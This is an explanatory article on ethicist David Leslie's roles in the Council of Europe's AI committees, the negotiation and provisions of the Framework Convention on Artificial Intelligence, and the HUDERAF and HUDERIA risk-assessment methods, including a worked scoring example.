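# David Leslie and the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence

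## Leslie's posts at the Council of Europe and the case for a treaty

David Leslie is an ethicist who studies how societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI). He holds a chair in ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London and directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to his Queen Mary staff profile, *Professor David Leslie*, he previously taught at Harvard, Yale and Princeton and now works on digital ethics, algorithmic accountability and the explainability of machine learning. Since late 2020 he has also worked with the Council of Europe on an international treaty about AI, first as a member of one of its committees and later as an adviser.

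The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. It has had 46 member states since it expelled Russia in March 2022. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Other relevant treaties are Convention 108 on personal data, which a later version known as 108+ updates, and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. On 17 May 2024 the organisation adopted a treaty on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for short. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and duties and lets each state choose the laws and measures to meet them. Later protocols or non-binding guidance can supply the detail. The AI convention binds the states that ratify it, and countries outside the Council of Europe can join.

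### The committees

Two committees prepared the treaty in succession. The first was the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). The Committee of Ministers, through which member governments take the organisation's decisions, adopted CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September 2019 (Council of Europe, 2019). The Council of Europe's announcement, *First meeting of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, described the task only as examining whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI could recommend a treaty and outline its contents, but it had no mandate to negotiate one.

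CAHAI split its work among groups. The Policy Development Group worked on the policy content and produced the feasibility study. In 2021, a Legal Framework Group began turning this work into possible elements of a treaty. Another group organised public consultation. A small elected Bureau steered the committee between its full meetings, called plenaries.

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 and negotiated the treaty. In September 2023 its Bureau was discussing the next steps in drafting the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, *Abridged Report*, 2023). When the committee elected its last Bureau, the Council of Europe said the CAI's mandate would run to the end of 2025. A new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies first met in April 2026 (Council of Europe, *Draft Meeting Report*, 2026).

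### Member, Bureau member, adviser

Leslie has held three kinds of post in this structure, with different levels of authority: national member, bureau member and specialist adviser. A national member sits on the committee for a state. Governments designated these members, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022), and could choose people from outside the civil service. The UK's member was Leslie, from the Turing Institute, and Belgium's was Peggy Valcke, a law professor at Leuven. Bureau members are elected from within the committee. They prepare its meetings and keep its discussions in order, but the plenary makes the decisions. A specialist adviser represents no state and supplies expertise and drafts, which the states can adopt, rewrite or set aside.

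Sources give different dates for Leslie's posts. On 2 July 2025 he told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had served on CAHAI's Bureau "from 2019" and had been a specialist adviser to the Council of Europe since 2021, according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). SXSW London's conference biography, *David Leslie*, dates his Bureau service to 2021-2022 and his appointment as adviser to the CAI to 2022.

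Both versions are wrong about the Bureau, according to the committee's papers. The Bureau first met on 19 November 2019 with seven members. The Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2019) names all seven, and Leslie is not among them. His name is also missing from the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) for the first plenary that week, where the space under "United Kingdom" is blank. In October 2020 the UK's member on the Policy Development Group was still someone else, Bethan Charnley of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body.

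Leslie joined CAHAI's Bureau in the weeks before its meeting of 23 November 2020, where the chair, Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, welcomed him and Andrei Dinculescu of Romania as newly elected members. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020) explains that the Committee of Ministers had just enlarged the Bureau from seven seats to nine. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) describes Leslie as still a Bureau member eleven months later. It also lists him among three UK members of the Policy Development Group, to which he was presenting HUDERAF, his team's proposed framework for assessing AI systems. The same report gives 30 November to 2 December 2021 as the dates of CAHAI's final plenary, so his Bureau service ran from late 2020 to about the end of 2021. The "2019" in the parliamentary evidence is the year CAHAI was founded, and may just be a slip in a spoken answer.

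The adviser's post is harder to date. The biography gives 2022, which fits an appointment to the CAI because the CAI did not exist before then. But Leslie told Parliament, more broadly, that he had advised "the Council of Europe" since 2021, when his institute was already writing HUDERAF at the request of the CAHAI Secretariat, that committee's permanent staff. Both dates could be right if they refer to different arrangements. It is also unclear how long he remained an adviser. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) for the CAI's November 2025 meeting names his colleague Morgan Briggs as the Turing Institute's expert and does not include Leslie, but he could have missed one meeting while still advising.

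### Who wrote the feasibility study

Late 2020 was a difficult time to join CAHAI for anyone hoping to shape its main product. The Policy Development Group, under Wolfgang Teves of the German justice ministry and Zoltán Turbék of the Hungarian foreign ministry, was already on the third version of its draft when it met in mid-October. Each chapter had lead coordinators. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), Turbék introduced the chapter on existing law as one of its drafters, and the Secretariat introduced three of the more general chapters. The report does not name the drafters of the other chapters.

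When Strojin welcomed Leslie, the draft had already gone to all of CAHAI and comments had come back. At the same meeting, Teves thanked the drafters for doing complex work in a very short time. The plenary went through the comments on 15-17 December and agreed a consolidated text. Leslie may well have commented in those last weeks, but neither the October nor the November report names him as a drafter. The study is best described as the work of the Policy Development Group and the Secretariat, and CAHAI as a whole then adopted it.

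### The argument, and what states said against it

The case for a treaty is that AI poses specific risks to rights, existing law leaves gaps, voluntary ethics codes do not close those gaps, and a binding treaty could. Governments resisted each of these claims while the text was still being negotiated.

CAHAI had commissioned preliminary expert reports, including one by Catelijne Muller, president of the Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ALLAI), on how AI affects rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. She told the July 2020 plenary that AI affects many of these rights, and that states should begin with what she called "Question Zero": whether they want a given application at all, considering its risks. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) also summarises her proposal for "red" zones, where AI would be severely restricted, and "green" zones, where it could develop.

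The Russian delegation objected to the colours in December. It argued that AI is used in education, media, courts and medicine, that no single line can be drawn across all of them, and that it would be better to assess the risk in each context and settle who is responsible for the consequences. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), Canada asked for a deeper analysis of all the risks at the next stage, and Switzerland asked for more work on democracy and the rule of law. These are fair complaints about precision, but they do little to weaken the claim itself, since a state that wants to assess risks case by case has already accepted that there are risks to assess. The claim looks weak on democracy. In October, members of the drafting group had themselves wondered how anyone would carry out an impact assessment on it.

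The claim about gaps in the law faced more difficulty. Alessandro Mantelero, a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, had mapped the binding instruments for CAHAI and found that they provided a common context but that AI needed something more specific. Ireland gave the example of the Budapest Convention, which covers offences against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer data. An AI system that causes harm without any such crime falls outside the convention, and amending that treaty alone would not be enough. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights also reported gaps, which left the people operating AI systems unsure how to interpret and apply the rules.

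The Netherlands, Sweden and Israel told the December plenary that the gap analysis was not clear or thorough enough. The Dutch delegation also considered existing liability rules sufficient and wanted new ones only for demonstrated gaps, and it thought disinformation was a matter for the EU. Switzerland replied that the chapter showed the gaps to a reasonable extent, given the limits on length.

The Dutch and Swedish objection seems the most serious one raised. A gap in the law can mean that no rule covers a harm, or that a rule covers it in general terms and nobody is sure how to apply it to a machine. Ireland's example is of the first kind, but much of the other evidence is of the second, including the agency's report and the remark by some participants that existing rights do not explicitly address AI-specific issues. Guidance or a few good court judgments might fix the second kind without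 a treaty. So the premise that the law is inadequate holds, but in fewer cases than such a general statement suggests.

On voluntary codes, CAHAI relied on a review of ethics guidelines and other non-binding documents ("soft law") on AI by Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, researchers at ETH Zurich. Such guidelines had multiplied since 2016. Many included transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but they differed on what these principles required, and only just over half of the documents mentioned human rights. Ienca and Vayena still thought soft law had a practical influence on developers and could inform binding rules later.

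The Dutch delegation made roughly that point in December, saying that an instrument's effectiveness is a separate question from its legal status and that hard law is not necessarily the best answer. Germany disagreed, arguing that effectiveness and legal certainty go together. The United States, an observer, had warned in July against stifling innovation, and in December it supported a mix of regulatory and non-regulatory instruments.

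The Zurich review covered what the documents contain, so it doesn't show whether companies obey them, and a code that never mentions human rights might still protect people in practice. The finding about rival interpretations is more useful, because a treaty with a body to follow up on it can give states a common place to settle what a principle requires. But a framework convention is also a set of general principles, so it is open to the same disagreements unless something more detailed comes with it.

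That worry bears on the last claim, that a binding instrument could do the job, and on the options that CAHAI weighed:

- extending existing treaties, for example through additional protocols;
- relying on soft law, which some delegates valued because it guides national legislators;
- writing a new convention or framework convention to cover AI across all sectors;
- combining a binding convention with soft-law instruments for specific areas.

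In October the Policy Development Group settled on the combination. Its members liked the flexibility, and some stressed that countries outside Europe could join a convention. The group also agreed that a convention would need a follow-up mechanism to be effective. By late November Teves was telling the Bureau that the group considered a legally binding instrument the most appropriate way forward. The Bureau welcomed clear guidance but warned against pre-empting the plenary.

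At the December plenary, the Netherlands, Russia, Sweden and Israel wanted a conclusion that did not promote one instrument over another. Russia and Sweden pointed out that the final choice of format belonged to the Committee of Ministers. Japan urged careful thought before any step towards a binding text and noted that states were designing rules for something they could not yet define. Spain and Switzerland had similar doubts about a definition, and Strojin deferred the question to the next stage. The binding option did have influential supporters. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had called for a binding instrument, and a Microsoft vice-president told the plenary that AI needed a legal framework.

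The objectors in that exchange complained that the drafters had chosen a treaty before finishing the comparison, but none argued that a treaty could not work. They had a point about the gap analysis, though the drafters had a decent answer on the choice of instrument. The combined option used soft law alongside a treaty limited to general duties, which need less revision as the technology changes.

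### The nine principles

The study also proposed nine principles for a legal framework: human dignity; prevention of harm; human freedom and autonomy; non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity; transparency and explainability; data protection and privacy; accountability and responsibility; democracy; and the rule of law. It attached rights for individuals and obligations for states to these principles.

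Delegations objected to what the study had attached to its principles, including a right not to be subject to automated decision-making. The Dutch delegation wanted room for exceptions to that right, since it saw nothing wrong with automating routine administrative decisions. The Netherlands and Sweden asked the drafters to make clear which rights already existed and which were new, and the Dutch also wanted every new right to be necessary, useful and proportionate. Finland said that economic and social rights were missing and doubted that liability for damage was a human rights question. Russia wanted the whole chapter in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that nobody has agreed on. Strojin replied that the study was a policy document identifying subjects for later work, not a draft treaty. The negotiators eventually wrote a different and shorter list of principles into the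 Framework Convention.

### The primer

Leslie does appear as first author on a companion to the study, a primer that the Turing Institute prepared in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) introduces the study's main ideas to a general, non-technical audience. CAHAI was about to consult the public, and the primer was meant to help people take part even if they would not read a long intergovernmental report. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords who had spoken at CAHAI's first plenary, wrote in the foreword that he hoped the primer would keep the debate from being left to "the specialist few".

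The six authors acknowledge that they took much of the content from the study, refer readers to "the original", and state that the opinions are their own and not necessarily the Council of Europe's official policy. This fits the view that Leslie interpreted the study but did not help draft it.

The primer explains the technology before it turns to law. It defines AI by its role in the world, as algorithmic models that carry out cognitive or perceptual tasks once reserved for humans. It then describes the main types of machine learning and follows an imaginary team that wants to predict crop yields, from planning the project and negotiating access to farm data through to training the model. The example teaches vocabulary, but it also shows that at each stage somebody makes a choice that can have legal or ethical consequences. The authors want the team to think about these consequences before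 it spends money on building the system.

The nine principles appear after chapters on human rights and on AI's risks and benefits. Leslie and colleagues present them as the basis for a framework that would apply across all sectors, and link each one to the rights and obligations that legislators could use to turn it into law. A reader who found "human dignity" too vague to judge could look at what it would require of a government. Further chapters cover existing legal instruments and tools for checking compliance. Leslie and colleagues wrote each chapter to be read on its own.

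It is a clear and well-pitched explainer, but it is less useful as a guide to how settled the argument was. In their introduction, the authors report the study's finding that current rules are inadequate to protect rights, democracy and the rule of law and unsuited to producing trustworthy AI, and add, "A new legal framework is needed." They do not mention there that several governments had questioned the gap analysis behind this finding only weeks or months before.

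## What the negotiators agreed, and what they left out

The governments that negotiated the treaty kept CAHAI's general plan for a binding convention built on broad principles but dropped several of its firmer proposals. CAHAI adopted the plan at its last plenary, in December 2021, in a paper on the "possible elements" of a legal framework. The paper outlined what binding and non-binding instruments could contain, according to the Council of Europe's *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting*.

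CAHAI wanted the treaty to cover companies as well as public bodies and to protect whistleblowers. It also wanted a right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system makes or informs, unless overriding grounds exclude it. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir of Iceland reports this in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which she wrote for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. After CAHAI had set out these positions, the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to write a framework convention that would apply across sectors and be "conducive to innovation".

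### The negotiations

The CAI held ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part alongside its members: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay, Argentina, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission represented the EU. According to the Explanatory Report, the treaty's official commentary, 68 representatives of civil society and industry were also observers (Council of Europe, 2024).

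The observers could attend the plenaries, but only potential parties to the treaty could take part in the smaller drafting group that met beforehand. This kept out the Assembly as well as the campaigners. Ævarsdóttir reports that the drafting group settled the treaty's scope at the very end and left the plenary no time for meaningful debate.

The CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality in February 2023 after delegations' positions had leaked. He said that negotiators must be able to take positions without being quoted in public, and that the aim was not to curtail transparency. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the organisation has long worked this way. In 1965 its ministers refused to publish negotiating papers and agreed to publish explanatory reports instead. Schneider's argument is a fair reason for keeping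 papers confidential but a weaker one for keeping observers out of the room, since they could have accepted the same confidentiality rule.

Some critics blamed the United States for the exclusion and for weaker safeguards. Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, finds the influence of any single state hard to document. When she asked the CAI's Secretariat for the preparatory papers in 2025, it replied that they were not open to the public. The drafts do show what changed:

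- The "zero draft" of June 2022 covered public and private actors alike. It gave people rights to see relevant records, to obtain human review and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. It also set out levels of risk, with bans for some unacceptable systems.
- The revised draft of January 2023 no longer had the risk levels.
- The draft of July 2023 lost most of the specific rights and the express statement that the treaty covered private actors. It also lost a rule on AI in the public sector, which in the zero draft had required a legal basis and a prior check that using the system was necessary and proportionate.
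- The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December 2023, after the second reading, still offered several options on scope. According to Ævarsdóttir, one of them included private actors in full.

The CAI finished its text in March 2024, the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

The same confidentiality limits what anyone can establish about Leslie's part. The public record does not identify him as the author of any article. The chair and the Secretariat prepared the revised zero draft, and the states then negotiated the text. Leslie's documented contribution is earlier and less direct. His team worked on HUDERAF, which the Turing Institute undertook to support CAHAI's paper on the possible elements, according to *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022). As an adviser to the CAI,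 he may also have commented on the treaty's wording, but the papers that could confirm this are confidential.

### Who has to comply

The Council of Europe (2024) published the final text as treaty number 225. The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that may influence physical or virtual environments. The negotiators took this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The treaty covers activities at any stage of a system's life, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

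Article 3 then sets two duties. Under paragraph 1(a), each state must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as contractors. Under paragraph 1(b), it must "address risks and impacts" from all other private actors in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. Each state must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

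Suppose a company uses an AI system to score job applications for its own vacancies and rejects the lowest-scoring candidates. If a ministry did this, or paid a recruitment firm to do it, paragraph 1(a) would apply. Because the company is hiring for itself, how the treaty applies depends on the declaration.

Norway chose to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Once the treaty binds Norway, the state will have to make sure the company's scoring respects equality and that someone assesses its risks. If the system could significantly affect human rights, a rejected applicant should also be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. The treaty lets states "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing Norwegian law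 may already meet some of these requirements.

The EU made the same choice but will carry it out through its AI Act, along with other EU law where relevant. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It makes exceptions, such as for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but not for systems that profile people. A tool that scores applicants on their personal characteristics would therefore probably count as high-risk, while one that only sorts files by format might not. An applicant's protection would depend on the Act's categories and on when its provisions start to apply.

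Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures". It would still have to address the risks of the hiring system, report on what it had done and respect its existing human rights obligations. But according to the Explanatory Report, a state can use administrative or voluntary measures instead of passing new legislation. A code of practice for recruiters might be enough, and a rejected applicant might gain no new way to find out how the system had scored them.

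Stoyanova thinks the two options are ultimately hard to tell apart because both leave states wide discretion, but the hiring example suggests a larger difference. Under Norway's option, a state must provide for particular things, such as information and a complaint channel, though it can choose how, while under Ukraine's it can decide that other measures are enough.

This was the most disputed part of the negotiations. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer, said the separate treatment of companies left an important gap in protection, because private firms develop and run many AI systems. The Assembly's legal affairs committee called it a "significant loophole". Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out if full coverage remained the default and opting out carried strict conditions.

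The drafters answer that the duty is binding even where the measures vary, and that they expect states with a looser approach to develop it over time. This answer has some substance, since states must report on how they deal with private actors. But nothing obliges a state to move from the looser option to the stricter one, so the critics seem right about the text.

### Security, defence and research

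Article 3 also limits the treaty in three areas. A state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake.

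Civil society groups objected most to the security exemption. They pointed out that human rights treaties usually deal with security by allowing lawful, necessary and proportionate restrictions. Ævarsdóttir made the same argument and noted that Convention 108+, the organisation's updated data protection treaty, also applies to national security, with exceptions. Her committee proposed treating security and defence together in this way.

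The drafters reply that the other treaties continue to apply, so any interference with rights still has to pass their tests. An intelligence agency therefore gains no new permission from the treaty, but it escapes the duties to manage risks and report on them, which are much of what the treaty adds to existing law. The drafters took the wording on defence from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes the subject.

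### Seven principles instead of nine

The feasibility study had proposed nine principles and the treaty has seven, in Articles 7 to 13. Most of the difference comes from regrouping.

| Feasibility study (2020) | Treaty (2024) |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Article 7, human dignity and individual autonomy |
| Human freedom and autonomy | Article 7, human dignity and individual autonomy |
| Transparency and explainability | Article 8, transparency and oversight |
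| Accountability and responsibility | Article 9, accountability and responsibility |
| Non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity | Article 10, equality and non-discrimination |
| Data protection and privacy | Article 11, privacy and personal data protection |
| Prevention of harm | No separate principle; partly covered by Article 16 on managing risks |
| Democracy | Article 5, a general obligation |
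| Rule of law | Article 5, a general obligation |
| No equivalent | Article 12, reliability |
| No equivalent | Article 13, safe innovation |

The two additions are among the treaty's least demanding provisions. States must take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and Article 13 only calls on them to enable supervised environments for testing AI. Article 8 is stricter, requiring transparency and oversight adequate for the context and the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content.

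The larger loss since 2020 is in the rights the study attached to its principles. According to Stoyanova, the study held that people should in principle be able to refuse to interact with an AI system, and to refuse AI decisions that could significantly affect their lives. The treaty contains neither right. It only requires states to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

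Ævarsdóttir also regretted that the treaty presents privacy and non-discrimination as principles when they are already rights in international law. The drafters' general position is that they did not intend to create new human rights and kept the principles broad so that states could apply them in changing circumstances. That does not quite answer her objection, because restating an existing right does not create a new one. The Council of Europe's earlier framework convention on national minorities does refer to individual rights.

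Stoyanova goes further, arguing that Article 4 does little to fix one of the gaps the study had found, that existing rights are not specific enough about AI. The article mainly tells states to keep AI consistent with the human rights obligations they already have. The drafters rely on each state's detailed human rights law to supply the specifics, but she doubts that this law is ready. When she wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on harm from an AI system. Still, she expects the seven principles to help courts work out what existing rights require, which would be useful, if slow.

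### Remedies and the management of risk

Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, to the extent that a state's international obligations already require them. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, states must ensure that relevant information is documented and, where appropriate, given to the people affected. The information must be enough for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". Those people must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Each state decides which effects are significant and when a system has substantially informed a decision, so two countries could treat the same hiring system differently.

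Article 16 deals with harm before it happens. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must, with some qualifications:

- take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and how likely its effects are;
- consider the views of those concerned, especially people whose rights the system may affect;
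- apply repeatedly throughout the system's life and include monitoring;
- document the risks, the impacts and the way of managing them;
- require testing before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate.

The article contains no assessment procedure. The drafters wanted a uniform approach but left states free to choose their methods, whether by sorting systems into risk classes in law or by requiring the organisations that run the systems to do the assessments. The CAI later adopted HUDERIA as a non-binding way to carry out the assessments.

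Unlike the EU's AI Act, the treaty has no risk categories of its own. Stoyanova doesn't think this makes it less protective. The exceptions to the Act's high-risk category are ambiguous, and a system that fits one of them is exempt from the category's duties. The treaty avoids that problem, but it is vague about what any given system requires.

The treaty also bans no uses of AI. Under Article 16(4), a state must "assess the need" for a ban, a moratorium or another measure where it considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, objected to the absence of "red lines". Amnesty International said that public facial recognition and predictive policing should be banned. The drafters answer that bans are grave measures, which states should consider only for unacceptable risks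 and after examining whether they can reduce the risk in other ways. That is a sensible test for governments, but it doesn't explain why the treaty couldn't prohibit any use itself.

In April 2024 the Assembly's committee proposed strengthening this paragraph to require states to set up mechanisms for bans, moratoriums or limits. This was one of eleven proposed amendments. Others would have added human review, protection for whistleblowers and a principle on health and the environment. Ministers adopted the text a month later without any of the eleven.

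### Oversight and ratification

The states that join the treaty will oversee it themselves through a Conference of the Parties. Each must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. States are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and individuals have no international body to complain to. Each state also needs at least one independent domestic oversight body with the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

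The national human rights institutions considered this too weak. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger treaty, agreed that the text fell short of what CAHAI's final report had led people to expect. He still thought the conference could make a difference, as similar committees had for the organisation's data protection and cybercrime conventions. That comparison is encouraging, but the treaty can have a similar effect only if enough states join.

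As of 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories to the treaty and one ratification. The signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe members and five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU member state is listed separately. Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had filed declarations about private actors, and the others can still do so when they ratify.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU does not count towards those three. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the day after the database's October listing, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027,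 so claims that it entered into force in 2025 are wrong.

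## How the proposed method assesses risks to human rights

The treaty has no assessment procedure of its own, but Leslie's team had drafted one before the negotiations began. On 11 October 2021, he presented the 355-page Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework (HUDERAF) to CAHAI's Policy Development Group.

The group did not adopt the document. Jan Kleijssen, then a Council of Europe director, told members at the start that they could discuss it and take note of it but would not approve it. The Secretariat called it simply a reference document, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. Members took note of it, attached its executive summary to their report and agreed that CAHAI's successor might develop the ideas further. They then approved a separate chapter on impact assessment, which the Secretariat had drafted for CAHAI's paper on the possible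 elements of a treaty. Some delegations wanted each country to define what an assessment should contain. Most of the group disagreed, but the method that governments eventually adopted is closer to what the minority wanted.

### The four variables

HUDERAF and the final method both describe a possible harm with four variables. Three of these make up its severity, following UN guidance on business and human rights.

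- **Scale** is how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it. HUDERAF also calls this gravity.
- **Scope** is how many people the harm affects and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far those people can get back to the position they were in before, or an equivalent one. HUDERAF calls this remediability.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is to happen. HUDERAF calls this likelihood.

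### How the 2021 framework scores a risk

*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* divides the work into four parts:

- a preliminary risk analysis, which is a long questionnaire that produces a first estimate of the risks;
- a stakeholder engagement process, for deciding whom to involve and how closely;
- an impact assessment, in which the project team and affected people examine each harm and plan how to reduce it;
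- an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the team has met goals such as safety and fairness.

In 2021 the name HUDERIA belonged only to the impact assessment. The CAI later used it for the whole method.

The first section of the questionnaire covers risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm that don't necessarily cause it. An answer can trigger a moderate, major or prohibitive factor. If a system will operate in a sector with vulnerable groups who could suffer disproportionately, the team gets a major factor and an instruction to concentrate on discrimination in its later work. If the team cannot establish that the system has a legal basis, it gets a prohibitive factor and the word "STOP", although it can still continue the questionnaire.

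The second section has forty prompts, each describing a possible harm, such as humiliation or discrimination. The team rates how likely each one is. The framework then calculates a "risk index number" (RIN) for each harm in two steps:

RIN = Severity Potential + Likelihood

Severity Potential = Gravity Potential + Number of Affected Rights-Holders

The scores come from three scales.

| Gravity potential | Affected rights-holders | Likelihood |
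|---|---|---|
| Moderate or minor: 1 | 1 to 10,000: 0.5 | Unlikely: 1 |
| Serious: 2 | 10,001 to 100,000: 1 | Possible: 2 |
| Critical: 3 | 100,001 to 1,000,000: 1.5 | Likely: 3 |
| Catastrophic: 4 | Over 1,000,000: 2 | Very likely: 4 |

A serious harm temporarily degrades someone's dignity, autonomy or integrity, while a critical one does so significantly and for a long time. Catastrophic harms include death, irreversible injury and loss of liberty. The team must assume the worst case when it scores gravity. Total scores range from 2.5 to 10, where 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

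Risk analysts more often multiply severity by likelihood. Leslie's team added the scores because it treated the scales as roughly logarithmic, with each step up standing for a multiple of the one below, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. On the scale for numbers of people, a tenfold increase adds half a point, so the number must grow about a hundredfold to raise the score as much as one step up in gravity does.

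### A worked example

Suppose a city runs a welfare-fraud system on 8,000 benefit claimants. The system sometimes stops payments to innocent people, and a few families lose their homes. A national agency runs a second system on 2 million claimants, but that system's mistakes only make people resend their documents. If losing a home counts as a critical harm (3) and the extra paperwork as a minor one (1), the city's system has a severity of 3.5 and the national one has a severity of 3.

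| Likelihood of the harm | City system: lost homes | National system: extra paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 4.5, low | 4, low |
| Possible | 5.5, moderate | 5, low |
| Likely | 6.5, high | 6, moderate |
| Very likely | 7.5, high | 7, high |

At equal likelihood, the lost homes always score half a point more, but the two harms would probably not be equally likely. If losing a home is possible and extra paperwork is very likely, the city's system scores 5.5 and the national one scores 7. Assuming these are each system's worst scores, the framework recommends full diligence and comprehensive stakeholder engagement for the paperwork, while the city may be able to take a more targeted approach to the lost homes. A method meant to protect human rights should instead require more care over the lost homes.

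The impact assessment should correct this. The team ranks harms by severity and leaves probability out, or considers it only afterwards. It also considers how easily each harm can be remedied, which the formula omits. A family can recover from losing its home only with serious difficulty, if at all, while resending a form takes some time and is annoying, so the team would put the families first. The early score still matters because it influences how many affected people the city consults before the assessment.

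The formula also accounts only crudely for the number of people harmed. Its score for affected people is based on everyone the system could affect, not just those who might suffer the particular harm. If the national system also caused a few hundred families to lose their homes, that harm would get the full 2 points for a system covering more than a million people, and a total of 7 if it were rated possible. This errs on the side of caution, but the total would be the same if hundreds of thousands of families lost their homes. The team is meant to revise the figure for each harm during the impact assessment.

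Leslie's team describes the scores as ranks, not measurements, and acknowledges that human rights have no fixed order of priority and that the results may be coarse. One of the framework's examples is inconsistent with its formula. The text rates a likely, serious harm to at most 10,000 people as high risk, but its total is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. The moderate band contains only two possible totals, 5.5 and 6, so changing the gravity or likelihood score by one step always moves a harm out of it.

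### The method that governments adopted

The CAI adopted the HUDERIA methodology on 28 November 2024, six months after ministers adopted the treaty. It adopted the first supporting materials, a set of resources for risk analysis, on 5 November 2025. The Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the resources a year later. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both and credits the Turing Institute with the original proposal.

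The method has four elements, followed by a continuing review. Users can change the order or apply only some of the elements.

**Context-based risk analysis (COBRA)** comes first and has four steps. In the scoping step, the city in the example would write down what its welfare system is for, what data the system uses, how much staff will intervene and whom it could affect. Next, the city would look for risk factors in the setting where it will use the system (such as a history of discrimination in benefit decisions), in how the developers built it, and in how it will be run (such as poor staff training). The city would then map the possible effects on particular rights and groups. Finally, it would make a first estimate of the four variables.

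The last step is triage. The assessment can end there if the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or would not affect them significantly. It also ends if the city rejects the system as incompatible with human rights. Systems with potentially serious effects may justify going on to the other elements.

Triage includes "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all, similar to the "Question Zero" that Catelijne Muller put to CAHAI in 2020. The city would ask whether its existing fraud checks would do the job better, whether the data is good enough, whether the effects would fall fairly on different groups, whether anyone could misuse the system, and whether it has the staff and money to manage the risks. These questions are meant to help users judge whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. Under that test alone, savings for many taxpayers could justify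 a grave harm to a few claimants. To guard against this, the method also requires users to answer separately whether the use is compatible with human rights, but the people answering may be the people who want to build the system.

**Stakeholder engagement** is optional and is meant to bring in the views of people the system could affect. Users identify the relevant groups, giving particular thought to those most at risk or with least influence over the system. They then reflect on how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. Finally, they set objectives, choose a way to consult people and carry it out.

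**The risk and impact assessment** is mainly for systems found during triage to pose significant risks. Users first examine how each harm could arise and look for harms that the earlier analysis missed. They then reassess each harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability, paying attention to groups who could suffer more. They also consider cumulative effects, such as those of several agencies using similar systems on the same people.

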